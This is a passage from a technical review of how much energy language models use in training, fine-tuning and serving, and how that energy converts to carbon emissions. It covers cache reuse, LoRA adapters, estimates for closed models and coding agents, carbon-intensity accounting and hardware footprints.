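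*Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) proposes that publishers sell stored caches of popular documents. It calculates that a cache for Qwen3 4B pays for itself by the second reading, but this result comes from a cost model, not an energy measurement. *Cache Your Prompt When It's Green* (2025) notes that effective caching needs large, fast storage. Main memory can be fast enough. Copying a 1.07 GB cache to the GPU over a 64 GB-per-second link takes 17 milliseconds, while recomputing it would take an H100 at least 130 milliseconds.

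### Serving one adapter or many

Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights avoids extra work during inference. But each merged model needs its own full copy of the weights (16 GB for Llama 3.1 8B), so requests for different merged models cannot share a single read of the weights from memory.

An operator can instead keep one copy of the original model and store the adapters separately. A rank-16 adapter for all seven matrices in each layer has about 42 million weights and takes 84 MB. Ten adapters and the shared model fit in 17 GB, compared with 160 GB for ten merged models. The server can then put requests for different adapters in the same batch. It multiplies every token by the shared weights and adds the output of that token's adapter.

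Suppose ten tuned models each have three requests in progress. With merged models, each reading of the weights serves three tokens and uses 0.69 J per token. With a shared model, each reading serves 30 tokens and uses 0.07 J per token, and reading the adapters adds less than 0.01 J.

Separate adapters also need extra kernels, two for each of the model's 224 large matrices. At 5 microseconds each, these kernels add 2.2 milliseconds to a decode step, or 0.27 J at idle draw. This raises energy per token by 13% for a single user but adds only 0.009 J per token in a batch of 30, if the software handles all ten adapters in the same kernels. Merging is therefore better when one tuned model receives nearly all the requests, and sharing when many tuned models each receive a few.

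### When full fine-tuning pays back

If a separate adapter makes inference more expensive, full fine-tuning could save energy over the model's lifetime despite its more expensive training. The break-even point is

number of passes = extra training energy of full fine-tuning ÷ energy it saves per pass

where one pass means running the model once over a test set. Akhmetzhanov and Park measured both quantities. For TinyLlama on SST-2, full fine-tuning took 94.7 Wh more than LoRA. One pass took 0.378 Wh with the fully tuned model and 0.489 Wh with LoRA, a difference of 0.11 Wh. Full fine-tuning would therefore pay back after about 860 passes. If a pass covers the 872 labelled sentences that researchers normally use to score SST-2, that is about 750,000 sentences.

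The result varies widely between tasks:

| TinyLlama task | Extra training energy | Saved per pass | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.7 Wh | 0.11 Wh | 860 passes |
| QNLI | 227.8 Wh | 0.37 Wh | 610 passes |
| STS-B | 13.8 Wh | 0.29 Wh | 47 passes |
| LaMP-1 | 112.4 Wh | 0.88 Wh | 130 passes |
| LaMP-2 | 84.4 Wh | 0.31 Wh | 270 passes |
| LaMP-3 | 443.1 Wh | 1.74 Wh | 250 passes |

These figures are a weak guide because, according to the study, the adapters were merged before inference. A merged model does the same work as a fully tuned one, so the energy per pass should be equal, and some of the difference may be measurement error. LoRA+, which produces an adapter of the same size, used 0.437 Wh per pass on SST-2, and its figures move the break-even point to about 1,560 passes. For Qwen3 1.7B on LaMP-3, LoRA used less energy than full fine-tuning in both training and inference,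 so full fine-tuning would never make up its extra training energy.

With a merged adapter, LoRA should keep its 94.7 Wh advantage on SST-2 no matter how long the model is used. Full fine-tuning could still save energy if it produced a more accurate model that needed fewer attempts per task, but on SST-2 the two methods were almost equally accurate.

### When cheaper serving leads to more use

A rebound effect occurs when making a service more efficient increases its use, which cancels some or all of the saving. The 27% average saving that Yang and Armour measured for FP8 would disappear if use grew by 37% (1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37). The 3.2-fold saving that Luo and colleagues found between their lowest and highest request rates would disappear if use grew by the same factor.

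Changes in how people use models can easily be that large. Yang and Armour compared 44 set-ups with and without a reasoning mode and found that turning it on raised energy use by a factor of about 3.7. Across the models Chung and colleagues tested, problem solving used 25 times as much energy per answer as conversation. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a coding agent used 2,989 kJ (0.83 kWh) on one software task, compared with 53.6 kJ for a problem from a standard mathematics test.

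These measurements show how quickly heavier use can outweigh efficiency gains, but not that lower costs caused the heavier use. People may choose reasoning models and agents because they give better results. Yang and Armour cite an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and will use more than twice as much by 2030, with AI as a major cause. A rebound effect could explain that growth, but so could demand that would have risen anyway. Separating the two would require comparing use before and after a change in cost, with other conditions unchanged.

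Stuhlmann and colleagues measured higher energy use per token for larger quantized models. Using freed memory to run a larger model can therefore raise electricity use even if the number of requests stays the same.

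## Estimating models that cannot be metered

Most people who need an energy figure for a large model can't access the machines that trained it or run it. They can estimate pretraining energy from the model's size and the amount of training text, usually to within a factor of two or three. Energy use is harder to estimate for commercial chatbots and coding agents, because their developers rarely publish their models' sizes. For one engineer's ten weeks of work with a coding agent, estimates from two methods differed by a factor of 25.

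### From operations to kilowatt-hours

The estimate for pretraining is

energy = operations ÷ operations per second × power × PUE

Suppose a model with 8 billion weights is trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. As in earlier examples, assume that each H100 reaches 40% of its peak rate and draws 600 W, that the rest of the server draws another 125 W per H100, and that the PUE is 1.2.

1. Training takes six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
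2. At 40% of 989 trillion operations per second, this takes 1.82 billion GPU-seconds, or about 506,000 GPU-hours.
3. At 725 W per GPU, the servers use 367 MWh.
4. Multiplying by the PUE gives 440 MWh for the facility.

The number of GPUs does not matter as long as each one keeps up the same speed, because twice as many GPUs finish in half the time.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model of this size, on about this much text. The model card lists 1.46 million GPU-hours on H100s, 2.9 times the estimate. At the same power and PUE, the training would use about 1,270 MWh. If the GPUs spent all those hours on the 7.2 × 10²³ operations, they averaged 14% of their peak rate.

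Attention, which the six-operation rule leaves out, adds about 13% for sequences of 8,192 tokens, which explains a small part of the gap. The card does not break down the remaining hours. They could include restarts, waiting for other GPUs, or later stages of training. The gap in energy is probably smaller than the gap in time, since a GPU running at 14% of its peak rate would normally draw less than 600 W.

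The assumed speed is therefore the weakest number in the calculation. Anyone who can find the developer's GPU-hours should start from step 3.

### The same method across thousands of models

*Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) estimated the training emissions of 5,227 models, each downloaded more than 5,000 times from Hugging Face's public repository. The total was about 60,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, give or take 24,000. Fine-tuned models accounted for about 4,000 tonnes of this.

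Fewer than 0.2% of the models on Hugging Face come with any energy or emissions figure, so the team sorted models by how much was known about them. It used hardware and GPU-hours, or the number of operations, where developers had published them. Where some details were missing, it filled them in from better-documented models. For the rest, it had little more than the number of weights, and sometimes not even that. The paper puts about half of the models in this last group, although its breakdown adds up to 6,638 models rather than 5,227.

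Some developers had published emissions, which allowed a comparison (figures in tonnes of CO2-equivalent):

| Model | Estimate | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52 | 62 |
| Llama 2 70B | 327 | 291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,010 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,176 | 8,930 |
| BLOOM | 25 | 24.7 |
| OLMoE | 30 | 18 |

Across 292 models with published emissions, the median error was 32%. Estimates were within a factor of two of the published figure for 74% of the models and within a factor of three for 82%. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the team first removed disclosures it considered unreliable, then the 5% of models with the largest errors and the 5% with the smallest. The estimates are also not fully independent of the published figures, because for well-documented models they can draw on the developer's own GPU-hours.

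The team also hid known details and repeated the estimates. With some details missing, 90% of the estimates changed by a factor of about 1.2 at most. With almost everything missing, the factor was about 2 at most. These factors show how much missing details affect the estimates, but they don't measure how far the estimates are from meter readings.

One step in the formula looks wrong. *Hugging Carbon* multiplies a GPU's rated power by its utilization, and divides its peak speed by the same utilization to get the running time. The two cancel, leaving

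energy = operations × (rated power ÷ peak speed) × PUE × time factor

Dividing rated power by peak speed assumes that a GPU running at 40% of its peak speed also draws 40% of its rated power, but in Enskat and Wiesner's measurements, power fell far less than speed did. For the 8B model above, this method gives 142 MWh of GPU energy, compared with 303 MWh at 600 W and 40% of peak speed. The time factor, which is meant to cover restarts and communication, would have to be about 2.1 to make up the difference.

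The paper also proposes emissions per operation as a standard measure and reports an average of 0.14 tonnes per EFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) for models that are not fine-tuned. The unit must be a mistake, because at that rate the 8B model alone would have caused about 100,000 tonnes of emissions, more than the total for all 5,227 models. If the figure is read as kilograms, the 8B model's emissions come to about 100 tonnes. Either way, fine-tuning caused about 64% more emissions per operation than other training, which the team attributes to less efficient hardware and dirtier electricity.

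### Failed runs and experiments

*Hugging Carbon* counts only the training of the released model. It leaves out failed experiments, searches for good settings and test versions, because developers seldom report them.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) found that development work on the OLMo models had about half the environmental impact of the final training runs. An estimate that covers only the final runs would therefore need to rise by about 50% to include development. The paper also found that power varied between about 15% and 85% of the hardware's maximum during training, which is another reason not to use rated power throughout.

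The ratio can be far higher for small models. Koniaris and colleagues used fifty times as many runs to search for good settings as for the training they reported. Developers of very large models cannot afford fifty full-sized trials and usually experiment at a smaller scale, so neither ratio is safe to apply to another project.

### What the 0.3 Wh figures include

The best-known figures for commercial chatbots come from 2025 and are all close to 0.3 Wh per request. Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini app in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways,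 and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, later gave a median of 0.31 Wh for large, well-optimized services.

| Figure | Basis | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 0.24 Wh | Measured in May 2025 | Accelerators, CPUs, main memory, idle machines, cooling and power losses |
| OpenAI, 0.34 Wh | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, 0.3 Wh | Calculated for GPT-4o on H100s | A short prompt and an answer of about 500 tokens |
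| Oviedo and colleagues, 0.31 Wh | Calculated | A range of assumptions, with the middle half of results at 0.16–0.60 Wh |

The close agreement between Epoch AI's estimate and OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh is only limited evidence that the estimate is accurate. Epoch AI had to guess that GPT-4o uses about 100 billion weights per token, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether OpenAI's figure includes cooling or idle servers.

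Google's figure is the only one with a published measurement method. Google measured power at the servers' power supplies over at least a day and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The figure includes the smaller models that route and rank prompts, but excludes training, data storage, users' devices and networks outside the data centre. Per prompt, the accelerators used 0.14 Wh, CPUs and main memory 0.06 Wh, idle machines 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power losses 0.02 Wh. Counting only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, would have given 0.10 Wh.

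Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt as the median, 0.24 Wh. If 60% of prompts went to models at or below 0.24 Wh, the median would be the same whether the other 40% used 1 Wh or 100 Wh each. Multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts therefore does not give Google's total energy use.

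All of these numbers are now out of date, though they remain a rough guide to short chats. Google reports that its median energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies a starting point of about 8 Wh. Some of that fall may have come from a smaller model handling the median prompt. Newer disclosures are scarce. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reported in late September that no AI company had published a comparison of its models' energy use.

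### Estimating from token counts

When a model's size is public, outsiders can estimate its energy use reasonably well. Vartziotis and colleagues compared the calculations in *From Tokens to Watt-hours* with published measurements of open models, using prompts and answers of 500 tokens each. The calculations were within about 5–27% of the measurements.

EcoLogits, a free tool that many organisations use for commercial models, estimates energy more simply, from the number of weights a model uses per token and the length of its answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared these estimates with CodeCarbon's measurements on 31 runs of four open models with 3 to 70 billion weights. In the median run, CodeCarbon measured 0.9 times the energy that EcoLogits predicted. Since Fischer found CodeCarbon 20–30% too low on one workstation, the true ratio may be slightly above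 1.

Neither test covers closed models, whose sizes are guesses, or very long prompts. EcoLogits's estimate does not depend on prompt length.

### CLEER and the choice of a stand-in

In September 2026, the research and advisory company Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), which uses measurements of open models to estimate closed ones:

1. The company measured more than 20 open models, with 20 billion to 2.8 trillion weights, in over 2,400 test runs. It varied the hardware, the batching and the way the software split each model across GPUs.
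2. It matched each closed model to the open models closest to it in observed performance.
3. It used the measured power curves of those stand-ins to project the closed model's energy per token.
4. It multiplied the result by the number of tokens in a typical chat or agent session.

Step 4 uses the same number of tokens for every model, according to Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*. The estimates therefore don't reflect the extra energy a model uses when it writes longer answers. The totals include the host server and idle capacity, and use a default PUE of 1.45.

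CLEER's estimates for the same task differed by more than a factor of 30 between models. The most capable tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus, used nearly four times as much energy on average as light ones such as Haiku. The cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one comparison in five, so price was an imperfect guide.

The second step is the weak one, because the speed at which a closed model answers depends on the number of users sharing the GPUs as well as on the model, and an outsider can observe only the speed. The method from the section on batching shows how much this can matter. With 4,096 tokens of context per user, an 8B model serving 64 users on one H100 and a 70B model serving 46 users on four H100s would both generate about 66 tokens per second for each user. The 8B model would use about 0.11 J per token and the 70B model about 0.64 J, nearly six times as much.

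One could tell these two apart by the quality of their answers. Quality would be less helpful for models that use only some of their weights for each token, since two equally good models can differ greatly in how many they use. A wrong guess about size can greatly change the energy estimate. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used 105 kWh under EcoLogits's lowest assumptions about the models' sizes and 585 kWh under its highest.

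Errors this large could reverse a fourfold difference between two models from different companies. Comparisons between models from one company are probably more reliable if the company serves them in similar ways, because the errors should then be in the same direction.

Agreement with published figures would not show that CLEER's estimates are accurate either, because Sustainable AI Group calibrated CLEER against the few that exist. CLEER's Gemini estimates start from Google's disclosure, since outsiders cannot measure the energy use of Google's chips. A better test would be to treat one of the open models as closed, pick its stand-in from the others, and compare the projected energy use with the measured value.

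### Why a typical prompt says little about agents

Suppose 90 of 100 requests are chats that use 0.3 Wh each, and the other ten are instructions to a coding agent that use 150 Wh each. The median is 0.3 Wh, but the average is 15.3 Wh, and the agent accounts for 98% of the energy. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning and agent requests use more than ten times the energy of ordinary ones, and that even this smaller difference can more than double total energy if 10% of requests are of this kind.

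An agent uses so much energy because one instruction sets off many calls to the model. After each step, such as reading a file, running a command or testing code, the agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model with the new result. Prompt caching lets the provider skip most of the prefill, but the model still must compare every new token with the whole cached conversation, and batching does not reduce that work.

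Three users of Claude Code have published estimates based on their own token records:

| Source | Period | Tokens | Estimated energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | One median session | 0.59 million | 41 Wh | 69 |
| The Climate Brink | 8 weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh (70–330) | 53 (22–103) |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, counting cache reads | 10 weeks | 0.99 billion | 248 kWh (105–585) | 250 (106–589) |
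| Vartziotis and colleagues, using EcoLogits | 10 weeks | 0.99 billion | 9.9 kWh | 10 |

In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated energy use from recorded token counts, without meter readings. He started with Epoch AI's estimate of 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 input tokens and divided that energy between input and output according to Anthropic's prices. He assigned cached tokens a tenth of the energy of new ones because they cost a tenth as much. His median session had 24 calls to the model, and he estimated that a median working day used 1,300 Wh.

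In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), Zeke Hausfather counted 1,138 instructions that led to more than 14,000 calls. He estimated that each instruction used about 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. His central estimate assumes that a cached token uses a tenth of the energy of a new one. About 96% of his tokens were cache reads, so the result depends heavily on that ratio, and a price list is poor evidence for it.

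*Re-Reading Is Not Free* tries to estimate the energy used by cache reads from physical principles. A typical call in its records had 804 new tokens, 153,355 cached tokens and 389 output tokens. EcoLogits estimates that this call uses 0.71 Wh. The paper's own method gives 0.66 Wh if cached tokens use no energy, 11.5 Wh if the model only reads them, and 30.1 Wh if it processes them all again.

The 11.5 Wh is probably too high. The team fitted its method to requests about a hundredth as long, and says its totals lie towards the high end of the plausible range. Estimating cache reads from the energy an H100 uses to stream data from memory could cut the lower total from 105 to 33 kWh. As a rough check, if the model's cache were the size of Llama 3.1 70B's, generating the 389 output tokens would require reading about 20 TB. That would take 0.5 Wh at the memory rate used in earlier sections, or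 1.1 Wh at the higher rate the team cites, compared with the team's lower estimate of 3.7 Wh for the same reads.

EcoLogits almost certainly underestimates the energy used by this kind of work, because it gives a call with 150,000 tokens of context the same estimate as one with none. The team's total was still 1.4 times EcoLogits's even after the team excluded the energy of cache reads. The evidence supports only a rough estimate for two months of heavy use, from tens to hundreds of kilowatt-hours.

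Other evidence supports estimates of this scale. Luo and colleagues metered 0.83 kWh for one software task, similar to Hausfather's median session of about 0.6 kWh, although they ran a single agent without the savings from batching. CLEER puts a typical agent session at 27 times the energy of a typical chat with the same model, and a heavy one at more than 100 times. Couch scaled his own energy use per dollar up to Anthropic's annual revenue of about $10 billion and got 85 MW for inference, close to an outside estimate of at least 80 MW. That makes a tenfold error less likely, but both numbers are rough.

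Anyone repeating these estimates should check the logs first. Claude Code writes several records for one response, each with the full token count, and Hausfather found that adding them up overstated his token count by a factor of 2.2. Tokens can also be undercounted when the agent hands work to a second copy of itself, called a subagent. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, the main log recorded only each subagent's last call and so missed nine-tenths of the subagents' tokens. Correcting this raised the energy estimate by only about 5%, because subagents did little of the work and mostly ran on a small model.

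In the same records, the amount of cached text per call grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a single task, so most of what the model reread came from earlier tasks. Starting a new session for each task would have cut the estimate from 248 to 97 kWh. The real saving would be smaller, since the agent would sometimes have to find the same information again.

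## Turning electricity into emissions

Converting an energy figure into emissions takes two multiplications and one addition. The result can still vary several-fold for the same run in the same building, because analysts can choose the carbon intensity in several accepted ways.

### The calculation

Operational emissions come from the electricity a run uses. Embodied emissions come from making the hardware and the building, and each run takes a share of them:

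operational emissions (g) = energy (kWh) × PUE × carbon intensity (g/kWh)

embodied emissions (g) = device-hours × embodied rate (g per device-hour)

The total is the sum of the two, in grams of CO2-equivalent. Özcan and colleagues use the same formula in their simulations.

Take the LoRA and QLoRA runs that Akhmetzhanov and Park measured for TinyLlama on SST-2, which used 83.6 Wh and 147.3 Wh. For a high-carbon case, Sustainable AI Group uses a PUE of 1.45 and 640 g/kWh, the intensity of electricity from gas generators on the data centre's own site. The operational emissions of the LoRA run are then:

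1. 83.6 Wh ÷ 1,000 = 0.0836 kWh for the GPU
2. 0.0836 kWh × 1.45 = 0.121 kWh for the facility
3. 0.121 kWh × 640 g/kWh = 78 g

For a low-carbon case, Jiang and Chen (2025), in *Carbon Scaling*, assume a PUE of 1.1 and 127 g/kWh.

| | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPU energy | 83.6 Wh | 147.3 Wh |
| Emissions at 640 g/kWh and PUE 1.45 | 78 g | 137 g |
| Emissions at 127 g/kWh and PUE 1.1 | 12 g | 21 g |

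QLoRA emits 76% more than LoRA at either site, but both methods emit 6.6 times as much at the high-carbon site as at the low-carbon one, so location matters more here than method. These figures cover only the GPU. If the rest of the workstation drew 100 W, the high-carbon totals would rise to 107 g for LoRA and 185 g for QLoRA.

Units are worth checking at each step. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), a paper on the company's AI chips (TPUs), estimates the emissions of training GPT-3. The paper correctly calculates 83 million grams, but then reports this as 83 million tonnes instead of 83 tonnes.

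### Average or marginal intensity

Average carbon intensity is a grid's total emissions divided by the electricity it generates in the same period. Marginal carbon intensity is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of whichever power plant responds to extra demand.

*Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* (Wiesner and Kao, 2025) cites life-cycle emissions of 820 g/kWh for coal and 48 g/kWh for large solar plants. A grid that gets half its electricity from each has an average intensity of 434 g/kWh. If a coal plant burns more fuel to supply an extra job, the marginal intensity is 820 g/kWh. If the job uses solar power that would otherwise be wasted, the marginal intensity is close to zero.

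*Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026) argues for using marginal emissions figures when an operator decides where or when to run a job. That decision changes the output of particular power plants, so an average over all plants does not accurately measure the resulting change in emissions.

Nobody can observe which power plant responded to a change in demand. Wiesner and Kao explain that marginal emissions figures come from models trained on past grid behaviour and prices, and that different models can give drastically different results. WattTime, a major provider of these figures, acknowledges that it has no ground truth to check them against. Electricity Maps, another data provider, has stopped offering marginal figures.

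A marginal figure also doesn't show how much surplus power is available. If many operators start jobs in response to the same signal, they may use up the surplus and cause a fossil-fuel plant to produce more. Wiesner and Kao would prefer grid operators to report surplus power directly, as California's already does. *Synergies between AI Computing and Power Systems* (2025) adds that following short-term marginal signals may raise emissions in the long run.

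Average intensity is the better choice for reporting a completed run, because anyone can check it against public data. When deciding whether to move a job, it makes sense to calculate both average and marginal intensity. If the move lowers the average but raises the marginal figure, it may not reduce emissions.

### Annual or hourly intensity

An annual average carbon intensity works well for a server that draws steady power all year, because the cleaner and dirtier hours balance out, but it can be badly wrong for a short run. Suppose a grid's intensity is 200 g/kWh at midday and 600 g/kWh at night, with an annual average of 400 g/kWh. At a PUE of 1.1, the LoRA run emits 18 g at midday or 55 g at night, but the annual average gives 37 g in either case.

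*Ichnos+* (2026), which presents a tool for estimating the footprint of scientific computing, recommends using the most detailed carbon intensity figures available for the time and place. For a run of several hours, this means multiplying each hour's energy by that hour's carbon intensity and adding the results.

Average intensity is also easier to plan around. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) compared two days, one week apart, and found that average intensity followed a similar pattern on both, while marginal intensity varied significantly.

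### The local grid or the electricity contracts

Companies report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based method uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. The market-based method uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, so a contract with a wind farm lowers the reported figure even if the local grid runs on coal.

Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives both figures for 2025. They cover purchased energy for the whole company, not only for AI (in millions of tonnes of CO2-equivalent):

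| Region | Location-based | Market-based |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| Total | 15.15 | 2.82 |

The location-based total is 5.4 times the market-based one. In North America the ratio is 15, and in Asia Pacific only 1.2.

Alphabet reports that it obtained renewable electricity equal to 100% of its annual use. Its market-based emissions are still above zero, probably because surplus contracts in one region cannot cover consumption in another. Two-thirds of the remaining emissions come from Asia Pacific. S&P Global (2026) reports that as little as 13% of the electricity for Google's data centres there was carbon-free, and cites the shortage of land for wind and solar power in Singapore, Taiwan and Japan.

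Annual matching can also hide fossil-fuel use within a region. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the current rules treat the United States and Canada as one market. A company can therefore match a data centre's consumption on a winter night with the summer output of a solar farm thousands of kilometres away. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for a proposal to make large organisations match their purchases to their consumption hour by hour, which is still under revision.

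Clean electricity can also be counted twice. If one company claims a wind farm's output by contract, other customers on the same grid should use a grid average that excludes that output. According to Ernst & Young's report, comprehensive averages of this kind exist only for Europe, so elsewhere two customers may count the same clean electricity.

The choice of emission factor can reverse a comparison between fine-tuning methods. Google's company-wide factors for 2023 were 366 g/kWh location-based and 135 g/kWh market-based, according to Schneider and colleagues. At a PUE of 1.1, the LoRA run emits 34 g with the location-based factor and 12 g with the market-based one. The QLoRA run emits 22 g with the market-based factor, so it would look cleaner than the LoRA run with the location-based factor. Comparisons should use the same factor for both methods, preferably a location-based one, since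 a contract does not change how much electricity a method uses. The 127 g/kWh in the low-carbon case is close to Google's market-based factor, so it may reflect contracts more than a clean local grid.

### Emissions from making the hardware

To share out a device's embodied emissions, divide its manufacturing footprint by the hours it will work over its lifetime. Each job then pays for the hours it occupies the device. According to NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, making a board with eight H100s emits 1,312 kg, or 164 kg per GPU. For a board with eight B200s, NVIDIA gives 2,274 kg, or 284 kg per GPU. Schneider and colleagues estimated the footprints of five of Google's TPUs. The hourly rates below assume that each device lasts six years and works 60% of the time, or about 31,500 hours:

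| Device | Embodied emissions | Rate per working hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 164 kg | 5.2 g |
| B200 | 284 kg | 9.0 g |
| TPU v5e | 402 kg | 13 g |
| TPU v6e | 692 kg | 22 g |
| TPU v5p | 1,101 kg | 35 g |

The Nvidia and Google figures are not directly comparable. Nvidia counts only the GPU board, up to the factory gate. Google also includes a share of the host server and the building, which together account for 517 kg of the TPU v5p's total. Anyone using the Nvidia figures should add an estimate for the rest of the server.

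Memory is the largest part of both Nvidia footprints, at 42% for the H100 board and 49% for the B200 board. Filling a GPU's memory barely changes its idle power, but making that memory emits about 68 kg per H100. A job that needs less memory can therefore reduce embodied emissions if it runs on a card with less memory.

Estimates for the individual parts are uncertain. Jiang and Chen assume 1.9 kg per gigabyte for this type of memory, which gives 152 kg for an H100's 80 GB, more than twice NVIDIA's figure for the memory. Their total of 167 kg nearly matches NVIDIA's 164 kg largely by luck, because their high estimate for the memory is offset by a low one of about 15 kg for the processor chip.

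A job's share of embodied emissions depends on device-hours, so a method that uses half as many devices in the same running time halves that share, even if it saves no electricity. At the H100's rate, two GPUs running for 10 hours account for 104 g, and one GPU running for 10 hours accounts for 52 g. If the single GPU needs 20 hours, the total is 104 g again. A method that doubles the running time on the same number of devices doubles the job's embodied emissions.

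A job's embodied emissions also include a share for GPUs it reserves but does not use. In the earlier estimate for a 70-billion-weight model, full fine-tuning took 29.5 GPU-hours on 14 H100s and LoRA took 19.7 on two, giving embodied emissions of 153 g and 102 g respectively. If each job reserves whole eight-GPU servers, full fine-tuning occupies 16 GPUs for 2.1 hours and LoRA occupies eight for 9.8 hours, which raises the figures to about 175 g and 410 g. Both are small compared with the roughly 10 kg from electricity at 400 g/kWh and a PUE of 1.2.

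Embodied emissions matter more for hardware that sits unused most of the time. The TinyLlama runs took 19 minutes with LoRA and 31 minutes with QLoRA. If the RTX 4090 had the H100's footprint and hourly rate, embodied emissions would add 1.7 g to the LoRA run and 2.7 g to the QLoRA run. But a card in a home computer might run only 500 hours a year. If it lasted six years, its rate would be 55 g per hour of use, and the runs would add 17 g and 28 g, more than their electricity emits in the low-carbon case.

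High utilization also lowers emissions per operation in data centres. Huang and Patterson (2026), in *AI infrastructure efficiency*, report that total emissions per operation on the TPU v5e fell by 43% in 15 months, mainly because average utilization rose by 72%. For Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, the same embodied emissions from manufacturing make up 23% of the total with market-based electricity figures but only 8% with location-based ones.

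### Moving or delaying a job

Operators can often delay fine-tuning jobs until cleaner electricity is available, or run them in another region. Chatbot users cannot wait several hours for an answer, so operators of interactive services can only change the location, as *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) points out. Using a distant data centre can slow the response.

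Running a job in a different place generally cuts emissions more than running it at a different time, according to *CarbonEdge* (2025). In *CATS* (2026), a simulation of AI jobs across several regions, moving jobs cut emissions by 38.4% and delaying them by 16.1%, compared with a scheduler that put speed first. Compared with a scheduler that already tried to reduce carbon, the savings were 27.8% and 1.7%. The simulation's absolute figures cannot be right, because 215 pounds of CO2 from 769 MWh would mean an impossibly low carbon intensity of 0.13 g/kWh. If the cause is a consistent unit error, the percentages are unaffected.

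The carbon saved by delaying a job depends on how long the job can wait. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021) tested jobs that normally run at about 1 a.m. Letting them start as much as four hours earlier or later saved almost nothing in Germany and California. With a window from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m., savings exceeded 10% in some regions. The gain in California came from waiting until after sunrise.

Estimates like these can be too high if they treat each job separately. *OpenDC-STEAM* (Niewenhuis, Talluri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data centre with three machines that delays five jobs until the same clean period. Only three jobs can start, and one of those has to restart later because its machine fails, so only two run on clean electricity. The machines also use power while idle. In the paper's simulations, which include such effects, the saving from delaying jobs is 7%.

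*Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (2026) combined both approaches and reported a much larger saving. The researchers trained a language model at several sites, almost entirely when the local grid had surplus renewable power. The run emitted 1.38 kg, compared with 11.4–27.1 kg for training in a single region, although all the runs used similar amounts of energy (36.0–37.7 kWh). These figures rely on WattTime's marginal intensities, which are very low during a surplus, so average intensities would probably show a smaller saving.

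Delaying a job is worthwhile if it is not urgent and another job can use the GPU in the meantime. A GPU that stays reserved during the wait can cancel the saving. Suppose a job uses 5 kWh and an eight-hour delay lowers the carbon intensity from 500 to 400 g/kWh. The delay saves 500 g. An H100 that waits with an open CUDA context at 120 W uses 0.96 kWh in that time, which adds about 430 g. The job should therefore release the GPU and start its program only when the cleaner period begins.

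## Choosing an accounting framework and reporting the result

The right accounting framework for a language model's emissions depends on how the figure will be used. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol is for an organisation's annual inventory, the Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification is for scoring a piece of software, and life-cycle assessment is for a product's whole life. Each use needs its own boundary and unit. In August 2026, a team led by the carbon-accounting company Watershed proposed a framework for companies that use other companies' models, in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026).

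| Framework | Question it answers | What it includes | Unit | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | How much did this organisation emit in a year? | Its own emissions, purchased energy and value chain | Tonnes per year | The organisation |
| SCI | How much does this software emit per unit of work? | Electricity and a share of hardware manufacture | Grams per request, user or other unit | The software's developer or operator |
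| Life-cycle assessment | What harm does this product cause over its life? | Every stage from raw materials to disposal, often including water and minerals | One defined use of the product | The developer or an outside analyst |
| August 2026 framework | How much of a model provider's emissions belong to this customer? | Serving and hardware, with training on a separate line | Kilograms per million tokens | The customer, ideally with the provider's data |

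### The Greenhouse Gas Protocol

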